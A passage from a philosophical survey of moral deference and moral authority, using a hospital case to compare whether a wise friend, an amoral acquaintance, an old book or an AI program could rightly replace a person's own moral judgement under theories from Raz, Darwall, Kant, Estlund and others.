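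Fileva (2022) raises a more serious objection in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*: people often rely on their own moral intuitions without understanding them. Most people judge different versions of the trolley dilemma differently, and philosophers have struggled for decades to say what the relevant difference is. Yet few of them object to relying on intuition. If a lack of understanding were the whole problem with deference, relying on intuition would be a problem too.

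Hills allows that people with poor moral judgement may do best to find a reliable adviser and do what the adviser says. Similarly, a temperate person has one glass of wine and stops, but someone who can't stop after one shouldn't copy her.

### Google Morals

Howell imagines a phone app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Gary consults it about everything. He wants to do the right thing, distrusts his own intuitions, and has no patience for moral theory. Howell thinks something would be wrong with this even if Gary knew the app was reliable.

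Howell thinks Gary's actions may all be right, but sees a problem with his character. A virtue such as generosity is a settled disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways, and in a virtuous person these support one another. Gary's belief that he should give money away comes from the application, so it reflects his wish to be right, not generosity. He might give the money but resent doing so. Howell compares him to someone who learns from an expert that *Aida* is a great opera and has no desire to hear it. Gary's beliefs are also disconnected from one another, so he can't tell what follows from them in the next case or notice subtle conflicts between them. Other people will find it hard to predict what he will demand of them.

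Two more characters are meant to show that more than understanding is missing. Urkel has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. He asks Google whether causing needless pain is bad and whether one may hang an innocent man to prevent a riot, then works out and explains everything else perfectly. Ursula, much like Sliwa's Julie, can't explain her actions very well but reliably does and feels the right thing. Ursula seems to be the better person, although Urkel would pass nearly all of Hills's tests.

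Howell also distinguishes kinds of deference by how troubling they are. Deferring about facts that bear on a moral question is usually fine. Asking a priest how one's own values balance in a particular case is somewhat troubling, since he then acts as a sort of calculator. The most troubling kind is adopting a basic value because somebody says so. The woman already cares about honesty and about sparing her father pain, so if the adviser is weighing those values, her deference is the somewhat troubling kind. She may not know that it is, which Howell thinks makes it worse.

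Hills replies that a belief learnt from someone else needn't be isolated, because it may fit with the person's other beliefs. Intuitions can be isolated too, since somebody might "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to his other views or caring much about it. Trusting an adviser could also be the first step towards a more integrated outlook, as it is for children. These replies seem right about any single belief. Gary is harder to defend because he never develops that outlook, so Howell's argument is stronger against a habit of deferring than against a woman who defers once, on a terrible evening.

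### Ordinary advice

The standard examples may also mislead us. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, describes Sam, who sees a child drowning in a lake, can't decide whether saving her is worth ruining an expensive suit, and phones a friend to ask. Sam's serious fault is that he needed to ask. Since he doesn't know the answer, phoning is the best thing he can do.

Eleanor stopped eating meat because a friend told her it was wrong. According to Sliwa, the problem is that thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and a different friend would have told her the opposite, not that Eleanor is ignorant of something obvious. Similarly, if experts dispute whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the question by believing whichever expert she happens to ask. In other cases, the problem is the person's motive. Susan, for example, asks her mother about every hard decision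 so that she can blame her mother if it goes badly.

Sliwa finds nothing odd about deferring in more ordinary cases. Tom and Sara wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents to pay more towards their wedding than her parents, who are less well off. Anna, a journalist, is going somewhere dangerous and doesn't know whether being vague with her family about it would be lying. The couple and Anna each ask a friend with good judgement and believe her.

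Tom and Sara have two good reasons to defer. First, they save money if the answer is yes, which may bias them, and thinking harder won't necessarily help because the same bias can affect their further thinking. Second, some people are better at making particular moral distinctions, much as experienced doctors are better at reading X-rays. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness. Hills cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but misses the less blatant cases. Jones thinks he should believe the women who can see them, even when he can't follow their reasons.

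Fileva suspects that this leaves Sliwa with no acceptable cases, because an adult who has to ask about an uncontroversial question is ignorant, and no adviser is reliable enough on a controversial one. But the wedding seems to fall in between, because it is hard for the couple but not publicly disputed. Fileva argues more convincingly that you can let a friend work out the tip at a restaurant simply because you can't be bothered, but you need a better reason to let her work out a moral question for you. Fileva concludes that there is a presumption against moral deference, which a good reason can overturn. Tom and Sara have a good reason, as does the woman at the hospital, so Sliwa and Fileva disagree less about these cases than they seem to.

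### When deferring is a duty

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, goes further than Sliwa and argues that deferring is sometimes a moral requirement:

1. A person ought to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, if all else is equal.
2. Sometimes deferring to a moral expert carries less risk of acting wrongly than following one's own judgement.
3. So, if all else is equal, a person in that position ought to defer.

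Suppose again that the woman is right about 70% of questions like this one, and the program about 85%. If a hundred people in her position all followed their own judgement, about thirty would act wrongly, compared with fifteen if they all deferred to the program. Wanting to exercise their own judgement would be a poor excuse to offer the fifteen additional fathers or aunts they had wronged.

All else may not be equal, because Hills and Howell think that deferring has a cost. We can give that cost a number, *c*, and another number, *h*, to the badness of getting the decision wrong. If her risk of error is *r* and the adviser's is *s*, deferring is better when

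(r − s) × h > c.

Suppose that wronging her father would be 100 units bad and giving up her own judgement would be 5 units bad. Deferring lowers the expected badness of a mistake by 15, from 30 to 15, which outweighs the 5, so she should defer. Now suppose she is wondering whether to tell her aunt that a hat doesn't suit her, and a mistake would be only 10 units bad. Deferring lowers the expected badness by only 1.5, from 3 to 1.5, which doesn't outweigh the 5, so she should decide for herself, even though the program is more likely to be right.

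Nobody can measure these units, but the inequality explains why the case for deferring depends on the stakes. Fileva reports that Enoch's argument is about high-stakes questions, such as whether a war is just, and accepts that high stakes can overturn the presumption against deferring. A person therefore has more reason to defer on whether a war is just than on a low-stakes question about hats.

An adviser that makes fewer mistakes may also make worse ones. Suppose the woman's mistakes are usually being too blunt, which is 20 units bad, and the program's are usually hiding something a person had a right to know, which is 60 units bad. With error rates of 30% for her and 15% for the program, the expected badness is 6 units if she decides for herself and 9 if she defers. Deferring would halve the number of mistakes but still make things worse. She therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes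 the adviser makes as well as how many, which makes the credentials problem harder.

Enoch agrees there is something "fishy" about moral deference, and explains it by the emotions that go with moral judgement. We want people to respond to the particular things that make an act wrong. A daughter who knows only that hiding the news is wrong can feel bad about doing something wrong, but not about her father asking for his son and everyone smiling at him. Fileva objects that a person can judge a distant disaster to be terrible without feeling distressed, and that nobody thinks this makes the judgement improper. That is true, but we expect people to feel more about their own parents than about strangers, so Enoch's explanation may still be right about the hospital.

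### What difference a non-agent makes

Most of these objections don't depend on what kind of thing the adviser is. Hills's shopkeeper fails to see the reasons for honesty whether he heard about it from a friend, a book or a program. Howell finds even deferring to oneself problematic. Suppose a man forgets all his values, then learns that he used to believe abortion was wrong. His former self was a moral agent with no motive to deceive him, yet it still seems wrong for him to adopt the belief just because he once held it.

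Howell defines deference as basing a belief on some act of believing, so strictly nobody can defer to a program that believes nothing. This makes little practical difference. Enoch says the unease about moral deference is part of a wider unease about relying on opaque moral evidence, which doesn't reveal why an act is right or wrong. Somebody who lived by a dial that reliably indicated "right" or "wrong" would seem as odd as Gary.

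One objection does get stronger when the adviser isn't an agent. Fileva thinks the unease about deference comes from a commitment to governing moral life collectively. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, explain her proposal as a duty to the moral community to use one's own moral reasoning. Anyone who doesn't is free-riding on other people's reasoning. If the woman defers to her friend, at least one member of the community has thought about the question, and the aunt can argue with the friend about it at the funeral. If she defers to the program, perhaps no member has. Her doing this once does little harm, but if most families on the ward do the same, hardly anyone is left to notice when the program is wrong. A revered preacher could have the same effect on a town, although he at least would be a member of the community who had thought about the question.

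Who is responsible also depends on whether the adviser is a person or a program. Howell notes that we hesitate to put all the blame on someone whose adviser deliberately misled her, because the adviser deserves part of it. A program that isn't a moral agent can't deserve any. Its makers might deserve some, but they know nothing about her father. If she defers to the program, she probably keeps more of the responsibility than if she had deferred to her friend, so she has a reason to be more careful about when she does it.

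### Losing the skill

Even if deferring is right each time, doing it often might make people worse at judging for themselves. Landes and colleagues take up this worry from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls it moral deskilling. People who let a device solve their moral problems get less practice at noticing what matters and weighing it, so the skill may fade. If the device then stops working, they are no better off than before they had it, and possibly worse.

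Deskilling also affects Enoch's argument. If a year of deferring reduces the woman's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the gap between her and the program grows from 15 percentage points to 25, and the case for deferring looks stronger. Each decision to defer could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave her making mistakes in 40% of the decisions she has to make alone.

To support the idea of deskilling, Landes and colleagues cite work by Dahmani and Bohbot for the claim that people who constantly use GPS lose some of their ability to find their way. This makes moral deskilling plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since finding a street may depend on quite different abilities from judging what to say to a dying man. Moral deskilling could be worse in that people may never notice it, whereas drivers discover they have lost their sense of direction when the GPS stops working. The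 experiments in which people followed a chatbot's advice show that many are willing to defer, and so to miss practice in moral judgement, but none measured whether anyone's judgement got worse.

A better test would be to give some people an adviser for several months, take it away, and compare their answers to new cases with those of people who never had one. Researchers could check whether the participants still noticed when a relevant detail changed, such as the father's memory. This wouldn't require an agreed list of right answers.

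Relying on advice can also build a skill. Sliwa points out that a junior doctor who asks a senior colleague about difficult X-rays gets better at reading them, and that someone who keeps asking a friend whether her emails sound rude may learn to hear it too. The junior doctor presumably forms an opinion of the X-ray first and then compares it with the colleague's, but Gary skips that step. His habit is also much easier to fall into with a program than with the friend at the hospital, who would get tired of being asked about everything.

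### Reasons instead of rulings

One proposed solution is for advisers to give reasons and let the person who asked decide. Landes and colleagues call it "learning by inspiration" when people use those reasons to see the answer for themselves instead of deferring.

A source doesn't need any beliefs to inspire someone. In one of their examples, Sonja, a biologist, and her colleague Rahij have a running joke of telling each other, "I read your new paper, you really messed up the stats." One day Rahij says it, and Sonja thinks back over her draft and realises that she did make a mistake, which Rahij knew nothing about. The old book and the program could help the woman in the same way, even if neither believes anything, so the proposal is particularly well suited to non-agent advisers.

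Landes and colleagues want designers to build "inspiration machines" instead of "authority machines", and favour a model proposed by Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers in 2020. As they describe it, this adviser works like Socrates: it supplies relevant facts, points out contradictions, vague concepts and signs of bias, and keeps asking the user why she thinks her best reason is the best one. They prefer it to Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser because the latter never prompts the user to question her own values. At the hospital, a Socratic adviser might ask what the father has said in the past about hearing bad news. The woman might then remember how angry he was when the doctors kept her mother's diagnosis from him, and know what to do and why.

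At least one AI company has adopted a similar ideal. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models includes a passage on helping people see further through legitimate argument. An adviser that worked this way could be better than its users at moral reasoning without asking them to take its word for anything.

Such an adviser would also weaken the case for deferring. If hearing the reasons raises the woman's accuracy from 70% to 80%, she gets most of the benefit of deferring and keeps the understanding. Deferring to the program, which is 85% accurate, would then reduce the expected badness by only another 5 units, the same amount we supposed giving up her own judgement would add.

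However, people can treat an inspiration machine as an authority. As Landes and colleagues acknowledge, "are you *sure* you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is phrased as a question but delivers a judgement. They think much depends on users' attitudes. People who read an argument may still simply be following the recommendation at the end, as many seemed to in the experiments on ChatGPT's advice. An adviser that only asks questions also influences the answer by choosing which questions to ask.

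The paper's standard of success is also open to doubt. It counts an adviser as improving people morally only if it improves their motives, regardless of whether they do the right thing. But the father has an interest in what his daughter does tonight, whatever the effect on her character. It also isn't obvious that Socratic questioning improves motives. Ethics professors have spent years answering such questions but don't seem to behave any better than their colleagues.

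Reasons can also be unhelpful. If the woman suspects that she is looking for an excuse to avoid a painful conversation, more reasons will make one easier to find. Sliwa thinks that people in her position may do better to take the advice and stop deliberating. Visiting hours are also nearly over, so a program that answers "what should I do?" by asking what she means by honesty is not much use to her.

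Forbidding advisers to give verdicts would therefore be a mistake. A reliable verdict is evidence, and an adviser that withholds it when she asks directly is deciding for her that she is better off without it. The adviser could give its reasons first and its verdict only if she wants it. She could also write down her own answer before she looks at the adviser's, as the junior doctor does.

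## Theories of moral authority

A nurse tells a visitor that visiting hours are over. The visitor thinks ten more minutes would do no harm, and she may be right. The nurse gives no argument and doesn't claim to know better. Most people would still say that the visitor ought to leave because the nurse told her to. The nurse has practical authority over visitors, meaning that her directives replace the visitors' own weighing of the reasons. In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that authority "removes the decision from one person to another".

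None of the four advisers has had this standing so far. When the woman defers to a reliable adviser, she treats its verdict as strong evidence about what she ought to do, and she can drop it if she finds better evidence. Philosophers call such a source an epistemic authority. Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify the more demanding step of subjecting one person's will to another's. A theory of moral authority has to give a condition under which a source's judgement should replace one's own, and it should let us work out whether only a moral agent can meet it.

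### The ideal observer

Perhaps a source's judgement should replace one's own if the source judges under perfect conditions. Roderick Firth described such conditions in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). On his analysis, to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Richard Brandt took this reaction to be a feeling of approval. An ideal observer knows every non-ethical fact, because Firth could not limit him to the morally relevant ones without assuming the account of morality he was trying to give. The observer can also picture all these facts at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal.

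None of the four advisers comes close to fitting Firth's description. The friend knows too little and is too fond of the woman to be disinterested. The program's training text covered more facts than anyone could read, but it contained nothing about this father, and the program's verdicts can change with the wording of the question. In 1956 the philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected that nothing fits Firth's description. One can reply that a standard may guide people even if nobody meets it, since we already discount our own moral opinions when we find that we were misinformed or had money at stake. But the woman still wouldn't know whom to follow. Her friend knows more than a stranger would but is less impartial, and Firth's list doesn't settle which of them is closer to the ideal.

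*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an adviser that works from its user's own values. It would meet some of Firth's conditions. It would be dispassionate, disinterested unless its user told it otherwise, and consistent, since the same values and facts would always produce the same advice. But it couldn't take in every fact, so the user's values would also determine which facts it looked for. A shopper who cares about animals would learn which eggs to buy, and somebody who wants to be a good Catholic could choose a version programmed by Catholic experts. Its advice would therefore take the form "if these are your principles, do this". Its designers would also add a few fixed limits, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal.

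This adviser's judgement could replace the woman's about what her values imply, but not about which values to have. Even this limited role is difficult because, as Elster (2023) points out in *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts*, a set of values rarely determines an answer, since the values are vague and conflict with one another. Norway's biotechnology act, for example, lists human dignity, human rights and personal integrity among its principles, but deriving a stem cell policy from that list takes a good deal more moral argument. Similarly, if the woman types in "honesty" and "sparing my father pain", the software still has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

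Giubilini and Savulescu expect the software to ask questions and to surprise its user, who can then revise her principles. Someone who asks for strictly utilitarian advice might learn that she should give away half her income, then decide that a third is enough, or that she isn't a utilitarian after all. That would be useful, but it leaves the hard part, deciding which principles to follow, to her own judgement.

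Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe an attempt to build an adviser of this general kind. In their system, several language models propose principles, argue against one another and score the considerations on each side. Kim and Ahn say the system is not a moral agent, and that its outputs gain moral standing only when people deliberate about them. They ran each of four designs 500 times, and the designs that used several models scored higher on giving reasons. But the system's own models did the scoring and no human ethicists took part, so the results don't show how close it comes to Firth's ideal.

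### Whether "otherwise normal" brings agency back in

Firth used "otherwise normal" to mean that the observer is like an average person in every other respect. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that their software is nothing like a person, but they suggest that the user is normal, so the user and the software together meet the condition. They therefore concede that the software alone doesn't meet it. Firth needed the condition because a being that knew every fact but never approved or disapproved of anything would have no verdict on whether to tell the father. Giubilini and Savulescu rely on the user's values to supply the reaction that, in Firth's theory, comes from the observer's normal psychology.

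So "otherwise normal" brings back something like feeling. Firth excluded emotions directed at particular people, such as jealousy, but this leaves room for approval. The acquaintance fails the condition because, although he is detached, he doesn't react. It is less clear that the condition brings back moral agency, because an observer doesn't have to act or be open to blame. Perhaps people acquire normal moral reactions only by growing up among others who hold them responsible, but Firth's theory doesn't depend on how the observer acquired his.

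Brandt raised a different problem with the condition. Normal people differ, so two ideal observers might know all the same facts and still react differently to telling the father. Firth's definition would then give no answer. One could add more conditions until the observers agree, but choosing those conditions seems to require the moral views that the theory was meant to supply. Setting the adviser to each user's values avoids the problem but gives up on a single answer.

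### Authority as a service

Raz's theory is less demanding, because a source needs only to guide a person better than that person's own judgement would. *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority* (McBride, 2011) quotes its central claim, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the second would comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Raz calls this the service conception because an authority serves people by helping them do what they already had reason to do.

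Raz adds the pre-emption thesis, that an authority's directive replaces some of a person's other reasons rather than just adding to them. An example makes this strong claim more plausible. Take again the 1,000 moral questions of which the woman gets 700 right and the program 850, with the program right in 255 of their 360 disagreements. If she always follows the program, she gets 850 right. Now suppose she overrules it whenever it seems wrong to her, which happens in half of their disagreements, and that she picks these no more accurately than chance. She then gets only 775 right, because overruling the program brings back some of her own mistakes.

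The example assumes that she can't tell which disagreements she is likely to be right about. If she feels especially sure in 60 of them and is right in 45 of those, she can overrule the program in just those 60 and get 880 right, which is better than following it every time. Raz allows roughly this kind of exception for mistakes that are clear, even if they aren't large. If exactly one number in a long column has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the addition. Likewise, if the program advises the woman to let her brother break the news, she can ignore the advice without rethinking the whole matter.

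Authority is also limited to matters on which getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, explains that this "independence condition" mainly protects people's freedom to shape their lives through their own commitments and relationships. Even if a program might choose the woman a better husband than she would, she would still have good reason to choose for herself. Whether to tell her father is less clearly a choice she should make for herself, because he has to live with the news. How to tell him seems more like hers to decide.

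The normal justification thesis doesn't mention moral agents. Kirby quotes Raz comparing following an authority to taking advice or using a technical device, because in each case a person's own judgement leads her to rely on it. But Raz also holds that authoritative directives should be based on the reasons that already apply to the people under them. On Kirby's reading, the authority has to derive its directives from its own attempt to weigh those reasons, so a coin that happened to give the right answers wouldn't qualify. According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2013), Raz also holds that a directive can't even claim authority unless it represents some agent's view of how people ought to behave, or people at least take it to do so.

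This kind of agent must make judgements but need not be open to blame. The acquaintance seems to qualify, since he has a view about what the woman should do. The old book's author had views, though not about this father. The program would qualify if it has views, or if it is enough that people take its output to express one.

People must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate, so the credentials problem limits authority as well as trust. Kirby finds that in some passages Raz requires people to actually believe that an authority is legitimate, and in others he doesn't. If belief isn't necessary, a sufficiently reliable program might already have authority over people who have never thought of trusting it, which is hard to accept.

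### The financial expert

Stephen Darwall objects to the normal justification thesis with an example that McBride discusses. Suppose that Darwall would provide better for his retirement if he simply followed a financial expert's instructions. The thesis then seems to imply that she has authority over him, but she has no right to his obedience, and he wrongs no one if he ignores her.

Raz replies that the financial adviser has only epistemic authority. Once she has told an investor which fund to choose and he believes her, he knows what to do as well as she does, so she no longer meets the condition. A law about which side of the road to drive on is different, because there is no correct side to know until someone has picked one and other drivers can be expected to keep to it.

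This reply greatly reduces the authority that the service conception gives to moral advisers. If the program prints "tell him" and the woman believes it, she doesn't need to obey it as well. Practical authority is mainly useful when several people need a common decision. If the woman told her father the truth and her aunt told him that his son was on his way, he would be worse off than if they had agreed on either answer. The family might therefore agree to do whatever the hospital chaplain says, or whatever the program prints, which might work just as well. But the program's authority would then come from their agreement, much as a traffic light's authority comes from the people who made the traffic laws.

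Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applies Raz's theory to belief. Another person's belief has authority for the woman if she judges conscientiously that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out herself. The fact that the person believes it then replaces her own reasons for and against believing it. Zagzebski thinks people can have this authority on moral and religious questions too. The woman's friend can meet the condition, and so can the acquaintance if he has moral beliefs and she has good grounds to rely on them. A program without beliefs can't meet the condition as stated, but the argument for the condition is about reaching the truth, and it would support relying on anything with a good enough record.

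Jennifer Lackey objects that people who let a source's belief replace their own reasons can't protect themselves from a bad source. Suppose an admired religious leader tells a follower that he is entitled to abuse her. If his belief replaces her reasons, she seems to have no way to recognise that he is wrong. Zagzebski can reply that the follower still has her reasons and can use them to judge whether he deserves her trust, even though they don't count towards the verdict itself. This reply is fair, but it helps only people who review their sources, and someone who has stopped weighing reasons may not notice when a review is due.

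### Being entitled to demand

Darwall thinks Raz's whole approach is wrong about where authority comes from. *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint* (Darwall 2007) gives the example of a man standing on a woman's foot. She can show him that she is in pain, perhaps just by wincing, and hope he wants the pain to stop. Or she can demand that he move. Her demand gives him a reason only if he accepts that she is entitled to make it, which also means accepting that she may complain if he ignores it. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on what one person can address to another.

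On this view, having practical authority means being entitled to make demands that others must answer for ignoring. Darwall defines authority, valid demands, responsibility to someone and second-personal reasons in terms of one another, and holds that a conclusion about any of them needs a premise that already involves at least one of them. The premise that the woman would do better by obeying the program involves none of them. Darwall's *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011) therefore argues that better conformity is the wrong kind of reason for authority, much as a bribe is the wrong kind of reason for believing that the earth is flat.

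Darwall also imagines a man who never steps on anyone's feet and lets this rule override everything else, but who denies that anybody may demand this of him. The rule replaces his other reasons, as Raz says a directive should, yet he recognises no authority. Similarly, if the woman resolved always to do what the program prints, its output would replace her own weighing of reasons, but she wouldn't have to answer to the program if she ignored the output.

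On this theory, the father is the person with authority at the hospital. He keeps asking, he can fairly demand an honest answer, and he can release his daughter from that demand by saying that he would rather not know. Her friend can insist that she not deceive him, as any member of the moral community could, but being wise gives the friend no additional authority. The acquaintance is a doubtful case, because someone who holds others to demands should also be able to hold himself to them. The book and the program can't demand anything, so the woman would owe the program no explanation for closing it, even if it printed "I insist".

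Himma's *The Nature of Authority* reaches a similar result for different reasons. It holds that authoritative directives come from rational, personal beings who claim a right to issue them, can impose their will, and back them with a threat. The nurse fits this account because the nurse can call security. But it excludes both the friend and the program, so it doesn't help the woman decide whose advice to take.

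One might make the same complaint about Darwall. She wants to know whose judgement should replace hers, but he tells her only whom she would wrong by ignoring that judgement. Darwall can reply that relying on something differs from being under its authority, and that Raz's theory blurs the difference.

A better objection for a defender of Raz is that the father can demand that his daughter take reasonable care over this decision. If she knows that following a particular adviser is the most careful thing to do, he can complain if she doesn't, whatever kind of thing the adviser is. Similarly, someone who ignores a smoke alarm and lets the neighbours' house burn is accountable to the neighbours, though not to the alarm. Darwall could accept this and still deny that the alarm has authority. But a non-agent adviser would then have much of the practical importance of an authority, because the daughter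 could be accountable to her father for ignoring it.

### One's own reason

Kant held that rational beings are subject only to moral laws they can regard themselves as having made. He called this autonomy, and it means that a moral command can't bind anyone merely because somebody issued it. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant applies this even to Jesus, whom people must compare with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as good. A year earlier, in his essay on enlightenment, he mocked people who find it convenient to have a book that understands for them and a pastor who has a conscience for them. Autonomy doesn't allow people to make up whatever morality suits them, though, because a law that comes from reason has to hold for every rational being.

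If Kant is right, all four advisers can offer the woman reasons, but none can make it her duty to tell her father. Being a moral agent gives the friend no advantage here, because the friend's conscience can't replace the woman's any more than the book can.

Robert Wolff's *In Defense of Anarchism* (1970) argues that this rules out authority altogether. An autonomous person may do what somebody tells him to do, but never because that person told him. Gur's *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (2024) compares this claim with Raz's theory. As Kirby explains, Raz agrees that people should never give up acting on their own judgement of what they ought to do, all things considered. But they can judge that they will do better by following someone else than by going over the details themselves, as a passenger does when she lets the pilot fly the plane.

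Raz seems right about the pilot. A Kantian can answer that moral requirements are different, because a passenger needs only to arrive, but a person is supposed to see for herself why she must tell the truth. This answer resembles Hills's complaint about deference, and the father's interest in the right decision counts against both.

A more serious objection is that people's own reason often fails them. Many slaveholders sincerely endorsed slavery. Kant would say that they reasoned badly and that sound reasoning never supported it, but a slaveholder couldn't tell whether his reasoning was sound by consulting his own judgement again. Kant's *Critique of Judgement* (1790) offers a basis for a reply, since it recommends thinking from the standpoint of everyone else. Advisers can help with that, including ones that aren't agents. An old book may present a standpoint that nobody in a slaveholder's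 town would have taken, though he still has to be willing to read it.

### Experts and bosses

Suppose the aunt learns of the program's record and tells the woman that she has to obey it. The woman could answer with a question from David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. A dietician, for example, may know exactly what the woman should eat but have no right to order her to eat it.

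Estlund argues mainly against government by the wise. He holds that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Even if some citizens are wiser, others can reasonably doubt it. They might suspect that a well-educated elite has biases that nobody has identified yet. The same doubt applies at least as strongly to a program that a company trained on text that few outsiders have seen.

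A flight attendant who takes charge after a crash seems to be a counterexample, since passengers ought to obey her although they never agreed to. Estlund, who uses this example, replies that it would have been wrong of them to refuse consent, so refusing wouldn't release them. One could argue that it would also be wrong to refuse to be ruled by very reliable advisers. But the attendant has authority largely because the passengers must act together at once and somebody has to direct them. The woman at the hospital doesn't face that kind of emergency. People also sometimes ought to follow guidance from something that has no authority over them, such as the lit strips on an aircraft floor that lead to the exit.

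*Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel 2012) and *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* make the related argument that Raz's service conception can't explain what makes a democratic government legitimate. A voter may be right that a new tax is worse than the one an expert would have designed, but most people think she still has to pay it.

Politicians face the question in practice, because governments often appoint ethics committees. Norway's government, for example, asked an expert group who should get COVID-19 vaccines first. On the usual view, experts should supply facts and politicians should supply values. Engineers estimate how likely a bridge is to collapse, and politicians decide how much risk to accept for shorter journeys. The philosopher Peter Singer defends ethics committees by arguing that politicians remain free to reject their advice.

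Elster thinks this is too hasty. Suppose a committee is more likely than a minister to be right about a moral question, and the minister can't follow its argument. Deferring to the committee would give its members more influence over the question than other citizens have, which conflicts with democratic equality, but ignoring it would put her at greater risk of getting the question wrong. Moral arguments can be this hard to follow, since some depend on decision theory or genetics and ministers have little time. A consultant's review of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body that writes reports on moral questions, found that some of its intended readers thought the reports too difficult.

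Elster's solution is that politicians must justify their policies with reasons that citizens can understand. If a moral argument is too complicated for the minister, it is probably too complicated for most citizens, so it couldn't have justified the policy and she doesn't need to defer. An obvious objection is that the truth about a policy may be complicated. Elster answers that citizens may still defer about complicated facts, and need to understand only the moral premises. This works to the extent that one can separate the facts from the moral premises, which is often difficult in bioethics. Elster also acknowledges the drawback that governments will sometimes have to do without moral knowledge that somebody has.

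The argument from equality can still apply when the adviser isn't an agent. Although a program isn't a citizen, people decided how to train it, and a minister who defers to it may give them influence. If fifty ministers consult the same program, a few engineers may have more influence over their decisions than any committee of philosophers, possibly without intending it. Deferring to an old book gives influence to someone who is dead, or to whoever gets to interpret it. In all these cases, the minister must still give reasons that people can understand, and "the program recommended it" wouldn't meet that requirement any more than "my wise friend recommended it" would.

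### Commands from a non-agent

All of these theories treat commands from something that isn't a moral agent as an odd case, but on one view of God, religious believers have obeyed such commands for centuries and regarded them as the highest authority. Brian Davies, a philosopher and Dominican friar, argues in *The Reality of God and the Problem of Evil* (2006) that God is not a moral agent. Moral agents have duties and can behave well or badly, but God, as the creator of everything, isn't one more individual whose conduct we can measure against a standard, and calling him good doesn't mean that he is well behaved.

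If Davies is right, moral authority doesn't always require moral agency, but this gives little support to the program's authority. Davies holds that God isn't a moral agent because the standards for moral agents don't apply to the source of all goodness, not because he lacks knowledge or will. The acquaintance, by contrast, lacks moral concern, and the book and the program may lack minds. The book might have authority at second hand if it records what God commanded, but then the authority is God's.

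Another question is why anyone should obey a being that has no moral obligations. Some theologians answer that God's commands bind because he is loving, but this seems to attribute moral qualities to him again. A follower of Thomas Aquinas such as Davies can say instead that God made human beings and therefore knows what is good for them. That answer resembles Raz's, because people would live better by following God's commands than by relying on their own judgement.

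Believers also have to identify which commands are God's. Kant argued that Abraham should have told the voice commanding him to kill his son that he was certain he ought not to do it, but not certain that the voice was God's. The same point applies to any source whose authority is supposed to be beyond question, because a person always needs some judgement of her own to decide that she has found it.

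### The theories compared

Several answers in the table depend on disputed claims about the advisers, especially about whether the program has beliefs.

| Theory | When a source's judgement should replace one's own | Must the source be a moral agent? | Wise friend | Man with no moral concern | Old book | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | When it is what any fully informed, impartial and otherwise normal observer would approve | No, but it needs normal human reactions | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |
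| The artificial adviser of Giubilini and Savulescu | When it applies one's own values better than one can oneself | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | In principle, but not about which values to have |
| Raz's service conception | When following it means complying better with reasons one already has, unless it matters more to decide for oneself | No, but its directives should express some agent's judgement | Mainly where people need a common decision | The same | Hardly, since its author knew nothing of the case | Doubtful, unless people agree to follow it |
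| Zagzebski's epistemic authority | When one conscientiously judges that believing it is likelier to lead to the truth | No, but it needs beliefs | Yes, if reliable | Yes, if he is reliable and has moral beliefs | Only through its author | Not strictly, though the argument extends to reliable sources |
| Darwall's second-personal authority | When the source is entitled to demand compliance and others must answer to it | Yes | As a member of the moral community, not as an expert | Doubtful | No | No |
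| Kantian autonomy | Never; a requirement binds only as one's own reason endorses it | Makes no difference | No | No | No | No |
| Estlund on political authority | When every reasonable point of view can accept the justification for its rule; expertise is not enough | Not stated, but being an expert never suffices | No | No | No | No |
| Divine authority, if Davies is right about God | When it is the command of the creator | No | No | No | Only as a record of God's commands | No |

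## Whether a non-agent may make the decision

If Darwall and Estlund are right, a program has no authority over anyone. But people who do have authority can delegate a decision to a program, which means letting it decide in their place. The woman at the hospital could let the program decide whether her father gets a message about his son, and an employer could let it decide whom to dismiss. Someone who takes advice still makes the final choice, even if she only chooses to trust the adviser, whereas someone who delegates may never look at the particular case. When a delegated decision is mistaken, it often harms someone other than the person who delegated it.

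Semler examines delegation with a case that sets aside worries about accuracy. Budget cuts force Camilla, an executive, to dismiss one of two employees. The choice is difficult but has a right answer, because the reasons for dismissing one of them are stronger. Camilla has no time to work it out, and company policy allows her to delegate. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system that has access to the company's records. The assistant manager and the system are equally reliable. Each would pick the person Camilla would have picked if she had taken the time, and each can supply good reasons to give the employee.

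The coin is a bad choice because it would be wrong half the time and can't supply reasons. (If the two employees were equal in every relevant respect, Semler thinks tossing a coin might be acceptable.) Asking the assistant is fine. Using the system seems to fall somewhere in between, and Semler argues that it is wrong:

1. Some decisions, such as whom to dismiss, should be moral actions.
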